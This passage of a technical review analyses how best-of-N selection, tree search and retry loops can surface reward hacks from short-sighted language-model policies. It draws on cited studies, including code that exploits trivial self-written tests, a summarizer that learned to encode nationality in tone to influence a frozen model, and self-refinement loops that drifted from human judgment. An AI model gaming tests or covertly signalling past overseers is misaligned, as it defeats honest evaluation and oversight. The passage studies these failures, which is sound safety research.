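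$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

and V can't have more turning points than Q. A single peak is therefore guaranteed when Q has a single peak, but not for every scorer.

The formula also shows why a scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to its safety at large N. At N = 64, about 47% of the returned samples come from the top 1% of scores. If scoring errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on true quality, quality keeps improving with N. If very large errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), the highest scores eventually become almost unrelated to quality, and best-of-N does no better on average than a random draw. When errors are larger for bad outputs than for good ones, even bell-curve errors can make best-of-N worse than choosing at random.

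A test with few samples can easily miss such a fault. Suppose a scorer is wrong only about the 0.1% of outputs it scores highest. Gui and colleagues' bound implies that this error can change the result by at most 3.2% of the full range of quality at N = 32, but by up to 26% at N = 300. They conclude that no finite pool of samples can show that quality will keep rising once N exceeds the pool's size. The company with the bug-fixing script could test 32 attempts per bug, find no problem, and still run into one at 300.

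### Evidence from code

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average. All six involved generating code, the kind of work that coding scaffolds do. With one reward model, correctness was highest when choosing from two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing from 32. With three others, choosing by score lowered correctness however many answers there were to choose from, by up to 17.1 points.

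In *Verification Trap*, another October 2026 study, the scorer was a set of model-written tests, much as in the trivial-tests example. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a misleading sentence into programming problems without changing the hidden tests that determined correctness. A model then wrote 64 programs and a verifier wrote tests to choose among them, both with the misleading sentence in their prompts. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the HumanEval+ benchmark, the selected program was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the original problems. In 12.0% of problems, up from 4.7%, the pool contained a correct program but the tests selected a wrong one.

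The misleading sentence also affected the tests. For this model, the share of tests with inputs that contradicted the sentence fell by 18.9 percentage points. When He and colleagues removed the sentence from only the verifier's prompt and kept the same pool of programs, selection failures became less common. This is good evidence that a mistake shared by the policy and the scorer caused part of the damage. However, the researchers planted the mistake themselves and used fairly small or older models, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

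### Proposed remedies

Soft best-of-N reduces the scorer's influence by drawing the returned sample at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyze when this helps. For ordinary best-of-N, they bound the shortfall from the best achievable quality by

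$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{proxy}}} + \sqrt{C_{\text{true}}}\right) + 2R_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{C_{\text{proxy}} - 1}{N}\right)}$$

Here ε is the square of the scorer's largest error, and R_max is the highest possible reward. C_true is 1 divided by the policy's probability of producing one of the truly best outputs, and C_proxy is the same quantity for the outputs that score highest. The last term shrinks as N grows, but the term containing the scorer's error doesn't, so extra samples can't compensate for a bad scorer. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, a weak reward model made results worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the damage.

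Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which finds the value of N or λ at which true quality peaks. In one test, they made the scorer wrong only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses. A well-chosen λ then improved true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. HedgeTune needs outputs whose true quality is known, and these may be hard to obtain for long agent tasks.

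Gui and colleagues' remedy also needs labeled outcomes. They use half the data to choose a cap on N and the other half to check it. On the six combinations with bad top scores, the cap raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32, about as much as a version of soft best-of-N did.

The right limit on N also depends on how much data went into the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence. Pushing K much beyond log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. Since K is roughly log N for best-of-N, a scorer trained on ten times as many comparisons can support about ten times as many samples. They tested up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 samples.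 In one main setting, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of unusual outputs. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. When the network predicts poorly, the response is probably unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a penalty from the response's score. The table shows peak accuracy and accuracy at N = 512, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers varied reasoning tasks.

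| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so part of the improvement came from ignoring a bad reward model. A penalty for unusual outputs may miss the trivial tests, because the policy writes them in one attempt out of twenty.

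*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking when quality means win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that an output wins. A judge comparing two finished programs may still miss the trivial tests unless it checks coverage.

In that example, lowering N helps but doesn't remove the cause. Best-of-10 still returns the exploit 9.6% of the time, nearly ten times the policy's own rate. Tests that the policy didn't write would address the cause more directly. Results from He and colleagues support this approach. Adding more samples or more tests of the same kind recovered little, while independent checks recovered 5.4 percentage points more.

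### What sampling cannot reach

Selection can't return anything the policy never produces. If the policy gives an output zero probability, F(y) and F⁻(y) are equal and π_N(y) is zero for every N. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. Suppose a plan needs ten particular steps, each with probability 0.2 given the ones before it. The whole plan has probability 0.2^10, so producing it once takes about 9.8 million attempts on average. That is more than 160 times the 60,000 samples in Gao and colleagues' largest run. The bug-fixing script's 300 attempts would have about a 0.003% chance of including the plan.

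Sampling whole trajectories therefore makes short hacks much more likely to appear than long ones. The two-step exploit takes only 100 attempts on average. Programs that evaluate unfinished work can find long plans with much less compute, because they don't have to get every step right in a single attempt.

Long plans can also be common if the policy tends to finish the plans it starts, as a model that has learned from human plans and programs may. The figure of 9.8 million holds only if completing the early steps doesn't make the later ones more likely. If the first step has probability 0.2 and each of the other nine then has probability 0.9, the whole plan appears in 7.7% of attempts, or about once in 13. Step-myopic training doesn't reward this tendency for its later results, but an overseer who approves of steps that fit an existing plan would reinforce it.

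## Searching over steps by looking ahead

Tree search scores unfinished work, keeps the promising parts and continues from there. In the trivial-tests example, the policy writes trivial tests with probability 0.05 and then exploits them with probability 0.2, so a program that samples complete attempts needs 100 of them on average to get both. If a scorer rates trivial tests highly as a first step, the program can search for each step separately. It draws tests until the scorer accepts a set, which takes 1/0.05 = 20 draws on average. It then keeps that set and draws code until some of it exploits the tests, which takes another 1/0.2 = 5 on average, for a total of 25 draws instead of 100.

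The saving grows quickly with the length of the plan. If a plan has ten steps and the policy samples each right step with probability 0.2, finding the plan by sampling complete attempts takes about 9.8 million attempts on average, because the probabilities multiply. With a scorer that recognizes each right step, it takes an average of 10 × 5 = 50 draws of single steps, because the expected number of draws for each step is simply added up.

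These totals leave out evaluation and assume a perfect scorer. Suppose instead that the scorer accepts every right step but also some wrong ones, and that the program starts over whenever a finished plan fails. The totals for the ten-step plan are then as follows.

| Wrong steps the scorer accepts | Right steps among those accepted | Finished plans that work | Average draws of single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
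| 0% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| 10% | 71% | 3.5% | about 1,030 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.0017% | about 984,000 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.00001% | about 98 million |

The plan is still easy to find when the scorer has a 10% error rate, but finding it takes a lot of computation again when the scorer accepts half of the wrong steps.

### How the program moves through the tree

The root of the tree is the task, each branch is a step, and each node is a partial trajectory. The policy proposes several next steps from a node, and the scorer evaluates them. The program then uses the scores to update its estimates for earlier nodes, which researchers call backing up the values. It chooses a node to continue from and repeats the process until it finds a solution or runs out of budget.

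The main methods differ in how much of the tree they keep. Greedy search samples several next steps, keeps the one with the highest score and discards the rest (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*). Beam search keeps the best N partial trajectories, samples K continuations of each, and keeps the best N of the resulting N × K. With N = 1, it is the same as greedy search.

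The data format change discussed earlier becomes useful many edits later. Suppose the scorer gives it 0.5 and a quick patch 0.6. The best next edit scores 0.9 after the format change and 0.6 after the patch. Greedy search keeps the patch and never reaches the 0.9. A beam search of width two keeps both and finds the better continuation one step later. But if the benefit takes twenty edits to show up in the scores, the format change has to stay in the top two throughout, because beam search can't return to a branch it has dropped.

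Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected branch. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go, and AlphaGo later used it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe four phases. The program selects a path down the existing tree, adds new steps at the end of it, lets the policy continue from there (a rollout), and passes the result back up the path. To select a path, it usually picks the step *a* in situation *s* that maximizes

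$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Q is the step's average result so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the step. The constant c determines how strongly the program favors steps it has rarely tried. Suppose that after 20 visits, the patch has an average of 0.6 from 15 tries and the format change has an average of 0.4 from 5. At c = 1, the totals are 1.05 for the patch and 1.17 for the format change, so the program tries the format change next. At c = 0.5, they are 0.82 and 0.79, so it tries the patch again.

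The program can value a step by the average or the maximum score of its rollouts. If four rollouts from one step score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and all the rollouts from another score 0.5, the average favors the second step (0.5 against 0.3) and the maximum favors the first (0.9 against 0.5). *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) associates averages with mathematics and maximums with code generation, where one program that passes its tests is enough. Using the maximum lets a single lucky or exploitative rollout determine the value of an early step.

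### Depth and the estimate at the leaves

A search that looks k steps ahead, in an environment without randomness, chooses its next step by

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_0}\ \max_{a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}} \left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k V(s_k)\right]$$

The sum covers the rewards the program finds by trying sequences of k steps. V(s_k) estimates the reward that comes after those steps, from the leaf where the search stops. The search program sets the discount factor here, so it can be 1 even if the policy's training used 0.

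The formula's foresight can come from the search depth k or from the value estimate V. If V is zero everywhere, the search counts only benefits that arrive within k steps. To find an edit's benefit twenty steps later, it must search sequences of 21 steps, and there are about 2.1 million of these even with two candidates per step. If V is accurate, the search can look one step ahead and still choose the edit, because V already includes the later benefit. The program then does almost no searching, and its foresight comes from whoever or whatever produced V.

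MONA's training objective has the same form at k = 1, with the overseer's approval replacing the leaf estimate. Farquhar and colleagues computed most of their camera-gridworld agents by value iteration, which works backward through the grid's known rules for M steps. The agent then acts greedily on the result. A search program could run the same calculation at inference, so their finding that agents block the camera more as M grows is also evidence about deep look-ahead, at least in an environment this small.

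### Improving on a short-sighted policy

The estimate at the leaf can come from the short-sighted policy itself. Let V_π(s) be the return that policy π collects on average from situation *s*, and let Q_π(s, a) be the return from taking step *a* first and then following π. Define a new policy π′ that always takes the step with the highest Q_π. The policy improvement theorem states that

$$V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

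The proof replaces the old policy's choices one at a time. Taking the best step now and following π afterwards is at least as good as following π from the start, so V_π(s) ≤ Q_π(s, π′(s)). The same is true in every later situation, so no replacement lowers the return. Once π′ makes every choice, the return is V_π′(s), which is therefore at least V_π(s).

The proof doesn't depend on what π learned to maximize. Q_π measures the total reward from a step and from what π does afterward, and it counts late rewards in full even if π ignored them during training. For example, a policy trained only on instantaneous rewards would prefer the quick patch, which gives a reward of 0.2, to the format change, which gives −0.1. Suppose finishing the feature gives a reward of 1, and this policy finishes it in 70% of runs after the format change but only 30% after the patch. The estimated return is −0.1 + 0.7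 = 0.6 for the format change and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for the patch. A program that picks the step with the higher estimated return makes the format change, although the policy alone would choose the patch.

Farquhar and colleagues use the theorem to show that MONA can improve on an expert whose expected returns serve as approval. In a search, the short-sighted policy takes the expert's place, and the program can repeat the process starting from the improved policy. In a finite problem with exact returns, enough repetitions produce an optimal policy.

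"Improvement" here means a higher measured return. If a program that exploits trivial tests gets a higher return than one that actually solves the task, the theorem guarantees progress toward the exploit too.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when the returns are estimates. If each estimate is off by at most ε, the chosen step can be worse than the policy's own choice by up to 2ε, and the loss over T steps can reach 2εT. With an error of 0.05 and 28 steps, the average on SWE-bench, the bound is 2.8, which is more than the difference between a pass and a fail. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any loss, although a real search may still do well.

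### The extreme case of a random policy

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how much foresight a program can get from a policy that does not look ahead. They built a collection of 155 deterministic games and gridworlds: 67 from Atari, 55 from Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. For each environment, they listed every possible state and computed the exact returns of a policy that picks every action at random. They then checked whether it was optimal to always take the action with the highest return under this random policy.

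It was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, or about two-thirds, including 80 of the 95 that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved within five million steps. Of the 51 environments where this approach was not optimal, PPO failed to solve 36 within that limit.

A random player wins more often from a good position than from a bad one, so its average results show which positions are good. To measure how much work this takes, Laidlaw and colleagues analyzed a simple search that tries every sequence of k actions and evaluates each leaf with *m* random rollouts. With A possible actions, they define the effective horizon as

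$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

where m_k is the number of rollouts per leaf needed to find an optimal policy at least half the time. The first term is depth and the second is the cost of a good enough estimate at the leaf. Suppose there are four actions, and that a search of depth 1 needs 256 rollouts per leaf while a search of depth 3 needs 4. The first has a value of 1 + 4 = 5 and the second 3 + 1 = 4, so here the deeper search is cheaper, with 256 rollouts per decision instead of 1,024.

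In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, every right action earns a reward, but all the rewards arrive at the end of the episode. The effective horizon stays short because the random rollouts run to the end and collect the rewards. The effective horizon is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that a game of that length could take about 10^25 steps of play to solve in the worst case, but two ordinary learning algorithms solved this one in fewer than 1.5 million.

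When only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. The ten-step plan is such a case if partial progress earns nothing and doesn't make later steps more likely. After the right first step, a rollout completes the plan with probability 0.2^9, about once in two million tries. A program that builds its scorer from rollouts would need millions of them before it could recognize the first step, and the rollout that succeeded would already contain the whole plan. The figure of 50 draws holds only if the scorer learned elsewhere what a good first step looks like, or if partial progress makes success visibly more likely.

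Adding some randomness doesn't remove the effect. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), a follow-up, tested environments that sometimes repeated the previous action. More than half could still be approximately solved by acting greedily on the random policy's returns, and many of the others needed only two to five steps of look-ahead.

These results come from games with at most 18 actions per step, while a language model can write an enormous number of messages. A trained policy narrows these to a few plausible candidates. Laidlaw and colleagues also replaced the random policy with pre-trained ones in 82 environments and found that the effective horizon predicted how much this helped. For a step-myopic coding model, the games are good evidence that the policy's lack of foresight doesn't by itself prevent a search from finding long plans, but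 they don't show how many rollouts a software task would need.

### What a step's score measures

Step scorers differ in how much information about outcomes they contain. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for a step's own correctness from scores for its value, the probability that it leads to a correct final answer. A correct step can have a low value if it doesn't help reach the answer, and a value scorer can favor a dubious step that often ends in success.

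Human judgments of whether each step is correct contain the least information about outcomes. The best-known collection, PRM800K, consists of human labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions. A search that uses these judgments as scores favors trivial tests only to the extent that they are easier to get right.

Success rates estimated from rollouts contain much more information. The program runs the policy to the end several times from each step and counts the successes. On the hard coding task where only 0.1% of attempts pass honestly, 50 rollouts after trivial tests would produce about ten passes, and 50 after thorough tests would usually produce none. The search would continue from the trivial tests even if the scorer did not represent cheating at all. Rollouts also require many policy calls. Running 50 before each of 28 steps would take about 20,000 calls, compared with 8,400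 for 300 complete attempts.

Developers can avoid this computation at inference by training a network to predict the success rates. Liu and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, which collects training labels with Monte Carlo tree search. It uses binary search to find the first mistake in a solution, so a 28-step solution needs about five checks instead of 28. AgentPRM learns values from the trajectories of agents that shop on a simulated website or play text games. A trained network will give trivial tests high values if similar tests led to passes in its training data, and it can do so without running any code.

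Researchers call any scorer of individual steps a "process reward model", so the term doesn't distinguish between kinds of scorer. Liu and colleagues describe a method that trains a model only on the quality of complete responses, then extracts step scores from it. Other systems output separate scores for correctness and value. Finding out whether a search selects steps for their consequences requires checking where the scorer's labels came from.

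### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues rank methods of producing approval by how safe they expect each to be. They wrote the ranking for training, but it is also useful for comparing the scorers in a search.

| Rank | How the overseer produces approval | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts how they would finish the task themselves and whether the step would help | The overseer must be able to plan the whole task |
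| 2 | Predicts how useful the step is if the AI system continues | The overseer must see why the step helps |
| 3 | Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack's high reward and not mention the hack |
| 4 | Finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and scores the result | The step can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
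| 5 | Lets the AI system finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | Only hacks that depend on details missing from the simulator lose their reward |
| 6 | Lets the AI system finish the task in the real environment and scores the result | The incentives are those of ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main language-model experiments. Having a person score candidate steps during a search, without seeing where the steps lead, is close to this method. Monte Carlo tree search corresponds to the fifth method if its rollouts run in a simulator, and to the sixth if they use live tools.

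The ranking rests mainly on argument, and Farquhar and colleagues left a full test to later work. Heath began one in the gridworld, using noisy and deliberately wrong approval as well as learned approval, but the training runs were too short to reveal much about the ranking.

Farquhar and colleagues did test one method from the lower half, in the loan task. A frozen copy of Gemini read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the model writing the summary got no credit for its own later decision, but it quickly learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone. The frozen model reacted to the tone, and its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. Myopic training had removed the incentive to coordinate with the model's own later step, but the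 model could still earn reward by influencing the frozen model.

This result came from training on thousands of scored summaries, which changed the model's weights so that it produced the signals without any search. A search with the same scorer would only choose among summaries the policy already writes, and any preference for a revealing tone would disappear when the search ended.

Two other details determine how far the result carries over to inference. The model already reacted to tone before any training, so a search over its summaries would have something to select. But scoring them also requires the right decision, which the researchers had in their data. A bank doesn't know in advance whether an applicant will repay. A bug-fixing program can get a usable outcome score at any time by running the tests. The experiment therefore suggests that rollouts can bring back multi-step hacks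 where a program can check outcomes during deployment. It doesn't indicate how often, because the researchers used rollouts to train a policy, not to guide a search.

### Gains and failures in practice

Early systems for language models, such as Tree of Thoughts in 2023, mostly let the policy score its own steps. RAP, from the same year, also used the model to predict the situation each step would lead to. Later systems added trained scorers or, for code, ran the programs.

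Wei and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that Monte Carlo methods routinely gain 10–40% in mathematics and program synthesis, and they consider search most effective where a program can reliably check the final answer. But these gains are measured against greedy decoding, which makes a single attempt by choosing the most probable token at each step. Best-of-N also beats a single attempt, so comparing against best-of-N would better test whether the tree itself helps.

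Cinquin and colleagues made that comparison on 23 sets of math problems. They used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and the step scorer its developers had trained for it.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, ranked by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
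| Beam search, width 4, cumulative scores | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always expanding the highest-scoring node | 46.0% |

No tree search beat best-of-8, although the searches generated considerably more text. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search showed no statistically significant difference from best-of-8, and greedy search was worse by a small but statistically significant margin. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help.

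The scorer seems to be the main cause. At least one of the eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the policy often produced right answers that the scorer failed to rank first. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier, and it was lower on problems unlike the scorer's training data. Best-of-N uses the score once, when it is most reliable, while greedy search depends on it at every step. The Monte Carlo version looked ahead to the end of each solution and used only the final scores, avoiding the weaker mid-solution estimates, which may be why it had the best average rank among the tree searches.

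Cinquin and colleagues tested one small model with one scorer, and expect the same failure only where a scorer has similar faults. Liu and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found that step scorers often beat scorers of whole answers in search and selection when reliable step scores are available. The two findings are compatible, and both groups agree that scorers generalize poorly to unfamiliar problems. Liu and colleagues add that a scorer's accuracy on a standard benchmark may not predict how well it guides a search.

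When a policy is step-myopic, a weak scorer limits both useful and harmful plans, but one kind may succeed when the other fails. A scorer that can't identify promising proof steps may still reliably detect that writing trivial tests leads to passes, because the effect on the pass rate is so large.

### Actions that the program cannot undo

A search has to try several continuations from the same situation. In mathematics this is easy, because the situation is only text and the program can delete a step and try another. In Wei and colleagues' formal model, each reasoning step leads to exactly one next state. Software work is nearly as easy if the program copies the project folder before each edit and restores it afterwards.

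When rollouts use live tools to send emails, make payments or delete data on someone else's server, even the discarded branches have real effects, though they don't appear in the plan that the program finally returns. For example, if each rollout sends a confirmation email and the program runs 50 rollouts, the customer receives 50 emails.

A program can avoid this by searching in a simulator, which may be a test copy of the real system or a model that predicts what each action would do. Predictions get worse the further ahead the program searches. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets 10 steps in a row right about 60% of the time and 28 steps about 24% of the time. A search for the highest predicted score also tends to find plans that score well only because the simulator is wrong.

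Randomness can mislead a search in a similar way. Suppose a faulty test passes 10% of the time regardless of the code. If the program backs up the maximum of 50 simulated runs, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them passes, but the step that led to that pass still has only a 10% chance of passing in the real run. Averaging the runs avoids this mistake but requires more rollouts.

Without a simulator, the program can still ask the policy for several candidate steps, score them, and execute only the best. It can't backtrack, so it can use greedy search but not beam or Monte Carlo tree search. Any foresight beyond the next step has to come from the scorer or the policy's proposals. Formal rules can also remove dangerous branches before the program reaches them. Wei and colleagues describe CEDAR, a system that limits an agent's permitted sequences of actions in this way.

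Many tasks mix both kinds of action. A coding system can try thousands of edits in a private copy and then release the result once. Look-ahead can select edits for their combined effect on the tests, but it can take the effects of the release into account only as far as the private copy reproduces them.

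## Agent loops, subtasks and models that call themselves

A tree search compares several possible steps before it takes one. Most agent scaffolds are simpler. They query the policy for a step, execute it, add the result to memory and repeat. No part of this loop estimates a return or compares possible futures, but the loop can still complete tasks that take dozens of steps.

### One bug, call by call

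Suppose a program crashes on dates before 1970, and the bug-fixing script sends the bug report to a step-myopic policy. On the first call, the policy writes a short plan, and the script saves it in a notes file. The plan is to reproduce the crash, find the code that reads dates, change the format the program stores them in, update the files that use it, and run the tests.

On the second call, the policy receives the goal text and the plan. Running the program on an old date is now an obvious next step, so the policy requests it and the script executes it. The observation is an error message with a file name and a line number. On the third call, the policy opens that file. By the tenth call, it has changed the date format, and the program now fails in six other places. On each of the next six calls, the policy fixes the place identified in the latest error message. On the seventeenth call,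 it outputs a message that it has finished, and the script runs the test suite. If a test fails, the script restores the original files and starts again. It stops when all the tests pass or after 300 attempts.

The policy's task in every call was to produce a useful next step. Later steps fit the earlier ones because the plan was in the text and the earlier edits were in the files.

| Part of the loop | What the next call can use | What the next attempt can use |
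|---|---|---|
| Goal text | All of it, because the script sends it again | All of it |
| Plan | Whatever remains in the notes file or the memory | Nothing, unless the script keeps the notes |
| Actions | Their effects on the files | Nothing, once the script restores the files |
| Observations | The part that still fits in the memory | Nothing, unless the script keeps a log |
| The policy's internal computation | Only the text it produced | Nothing |
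| Test results and attempt count | Whatever the script passes on | Whatever the script passes on |

The loop also makes long tasks more reliable, because each observation gives the policy a chance to correct a mistake. In the earlier simulator example, 95% reliability per step left 24% of 28-step sequences free of errors. If a policy with the same reliability can use error messages to repair four out of five mistakes, each step is in effect 99% reliable, and a 28-step task succeeds 75% of the time.

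The policy produced the plan. It had learned from human text how programmers fix bugs, and its overseer approved of sensible plans. The loop kept the plan available for sixteen more calls.

### Retrying until a check passes

Outcomes affect the loop through the test suite. Retrying until the tests pass is best-of-N selection done in sequence, which saves computation because the script can stop at the first pass. The chance of success is the same for a given maximum number of attempts. If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts passes with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. At p = 10%, that probability is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22.

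If each attempt passes with probability p and the number of attempts is unlimited, the script makes 1/p attempts on average. It never returns a failing attempt, and each passing attempt becomes 1/p times as likely as under the policy alone. The KL divergence from the policy is therefore ln(1/p), which is 0.7 if half of all attempts pass, 4.6 if 1% pass and 6.9 if 0.1% pass. An open-ended retry rule therefore selects more strongly as the task gets harder, whereas in best-of-N the operator limits the strength of selection by choosing N.

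This matters most when the check has a flaw. On the hard coding task discussed earlier, where cheating passes ten times as often as honest work, 10 of every 11 attempts that a retry loop accepts are cheats, whatever the limit on retries. If a task has no honest solution, the loop can only end by exploiting the check or running out of budget.

A scaffold can also retry parts of a task. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, describe a loop with a prover and a verifier, each of which is a language model or a tool. The prover writes a proof, and the verifier labels it correct, wrong or incomplete. If the proof is wrong, the prover tries again from a different starting point, up to a fixed limit. If it is incomplete, the verifier lists the missing subgoals and the program sends each to the prover as a new task.

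Checking each part separately saves work for the same reason as in a tree search. Suppose a proof needs three subgoals, the prover gets each one right 30% of the time, and the verifier is perfect. Ten attempts at the whole proof have a 24% chance of producing a correct one, while ten attempts at each subgoal have a 92% chance of proving all three.

### Feedback without training

Attempts are rarely independent, because many scripts add the last failure message to the next prompt. This usually helps, but if the message names the failed test and its input, the policy can also write code that recognizes that input. The feedback then raises the probability of a false pass from one attempt to the next, even though the weights stay the same.

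*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) measured an effect of this kind with college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the process repeated five times. The researchers used 23 essays and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and hired 23 people to grade the results. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series.

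With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell on the last rewrite. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A third copy of the model graded each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge the essays about as well as people did, but only when it had not taken part in the revisions.

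The gap between the judge's scores and the human graders' scores depended mainly on shared history. The gap was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier versions, and it grew when both saw three versions instead of one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues think two copies of one model with the same context come to share the same misreadings of the rubric. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the scores humans gave its writing were rising by the end.

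This loop always kept the newest draft, so it involved no selection. Each rewrite was a reasonable response to the last set of comments, and the drift came from repeating the exchange. Both models date from the period when preference training used single replies, so the experiment is fairly close to a step-myopic policy in a scaffold. However, it is small and old, and it covers one kind of writing.

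Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. The tweets became more toxic as engagement rose. Engagement was the stated goal in that case, so the score measured what it was meant to measure, and the toxicity was a side effect.

Later papers treat this kind of loop as a form of learning. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gives a model only numerical scores for its past answers, and the model must infer from them what a better answer would look like. The paper warns that when models criticize themselves in words, invented feedback can accumulate until performance collapses. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), from the LASR Labs research program, argues that in-context learning can lead honest models to hack their rewards.

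### Calling the same model on smaller problems

A policy that can request tools can also request another call to itself. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early system that did this. A model working in a coding session could open a child session for a subtask and receive an answer. This ability was crucial for solving the tasks in the paper's experiments.

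Yang and colleagues reduce the idea to two operations. A "call" pauses the current text and starts a new one that contains only the subproblem. A "return" deletes the new text and passes its answer to the paused one. The texts form a stack, and the model reads only the top one. The model can therefore carry out a large computation while reading only a small part of it in each call.

They prove how much this helps when the context, the text a model can read at once, is limited to length S. With enough nested calls, a recursive model can solve any problem that an ordinary computer could solve in a number of steps exponential in S, as long as S is at least the length of the problem. A model working in one continuous text would need an exponentially longer context. If the nesting has a fixed maximum depth, the recursive model can do no more than one that periodically summarizes its work. In this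 analysis, more elaborate scaffolds add no computational power beyond call and return, although they may be more practical.

In the proof, each call keeps the original problem and an index of its position in the computation. For a trillion steps, that index is only about 40 bits long. But the stack may become exponentially deep, and the program may solve the same subproblem many times. The theorem also concerns small networks built for the purpose, so it doesn't show whether a trained model would find a useful way to divide a problem.

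For their experiments, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles where the task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. The training examples came from a standard backtracking procedure that sets one variable, simplifies the conditions, passes the smaller puzzle to a new call, and tries the opposite value if that fails. The model learned to predict the next local decision, with no reward for solving the whole puzzle.

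The fine-tuned model was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which it had not seen in training. Larger models, including GPT-4o, stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing on the hard puzzles, but they were only prompted, so the comparison favors the fine-tuned model. A second experiment, on a 4×4 version of Go, trained three small networks of equal size on the same solver's records. On positions that needed longer searches than the training examples, the recursive network reproduced the solver's full reasoning 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the network that wrote one continuous text and 5.6% for the one that could erase and summarize its work.

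This is the clearest case here of local training producing a long search. The foresight came from the solver that wrote the examples, and the stack let the policy search further than it had in training.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) instead gives existing models this ability through a prompt. The scaffold stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session and at first shows the model only a description of it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect the text, split it and call a model on the pieces. Variables persist between turns, but only a short extract of any printed output goes back into the model's context. The loop ends when the code sets a variable named "Final".

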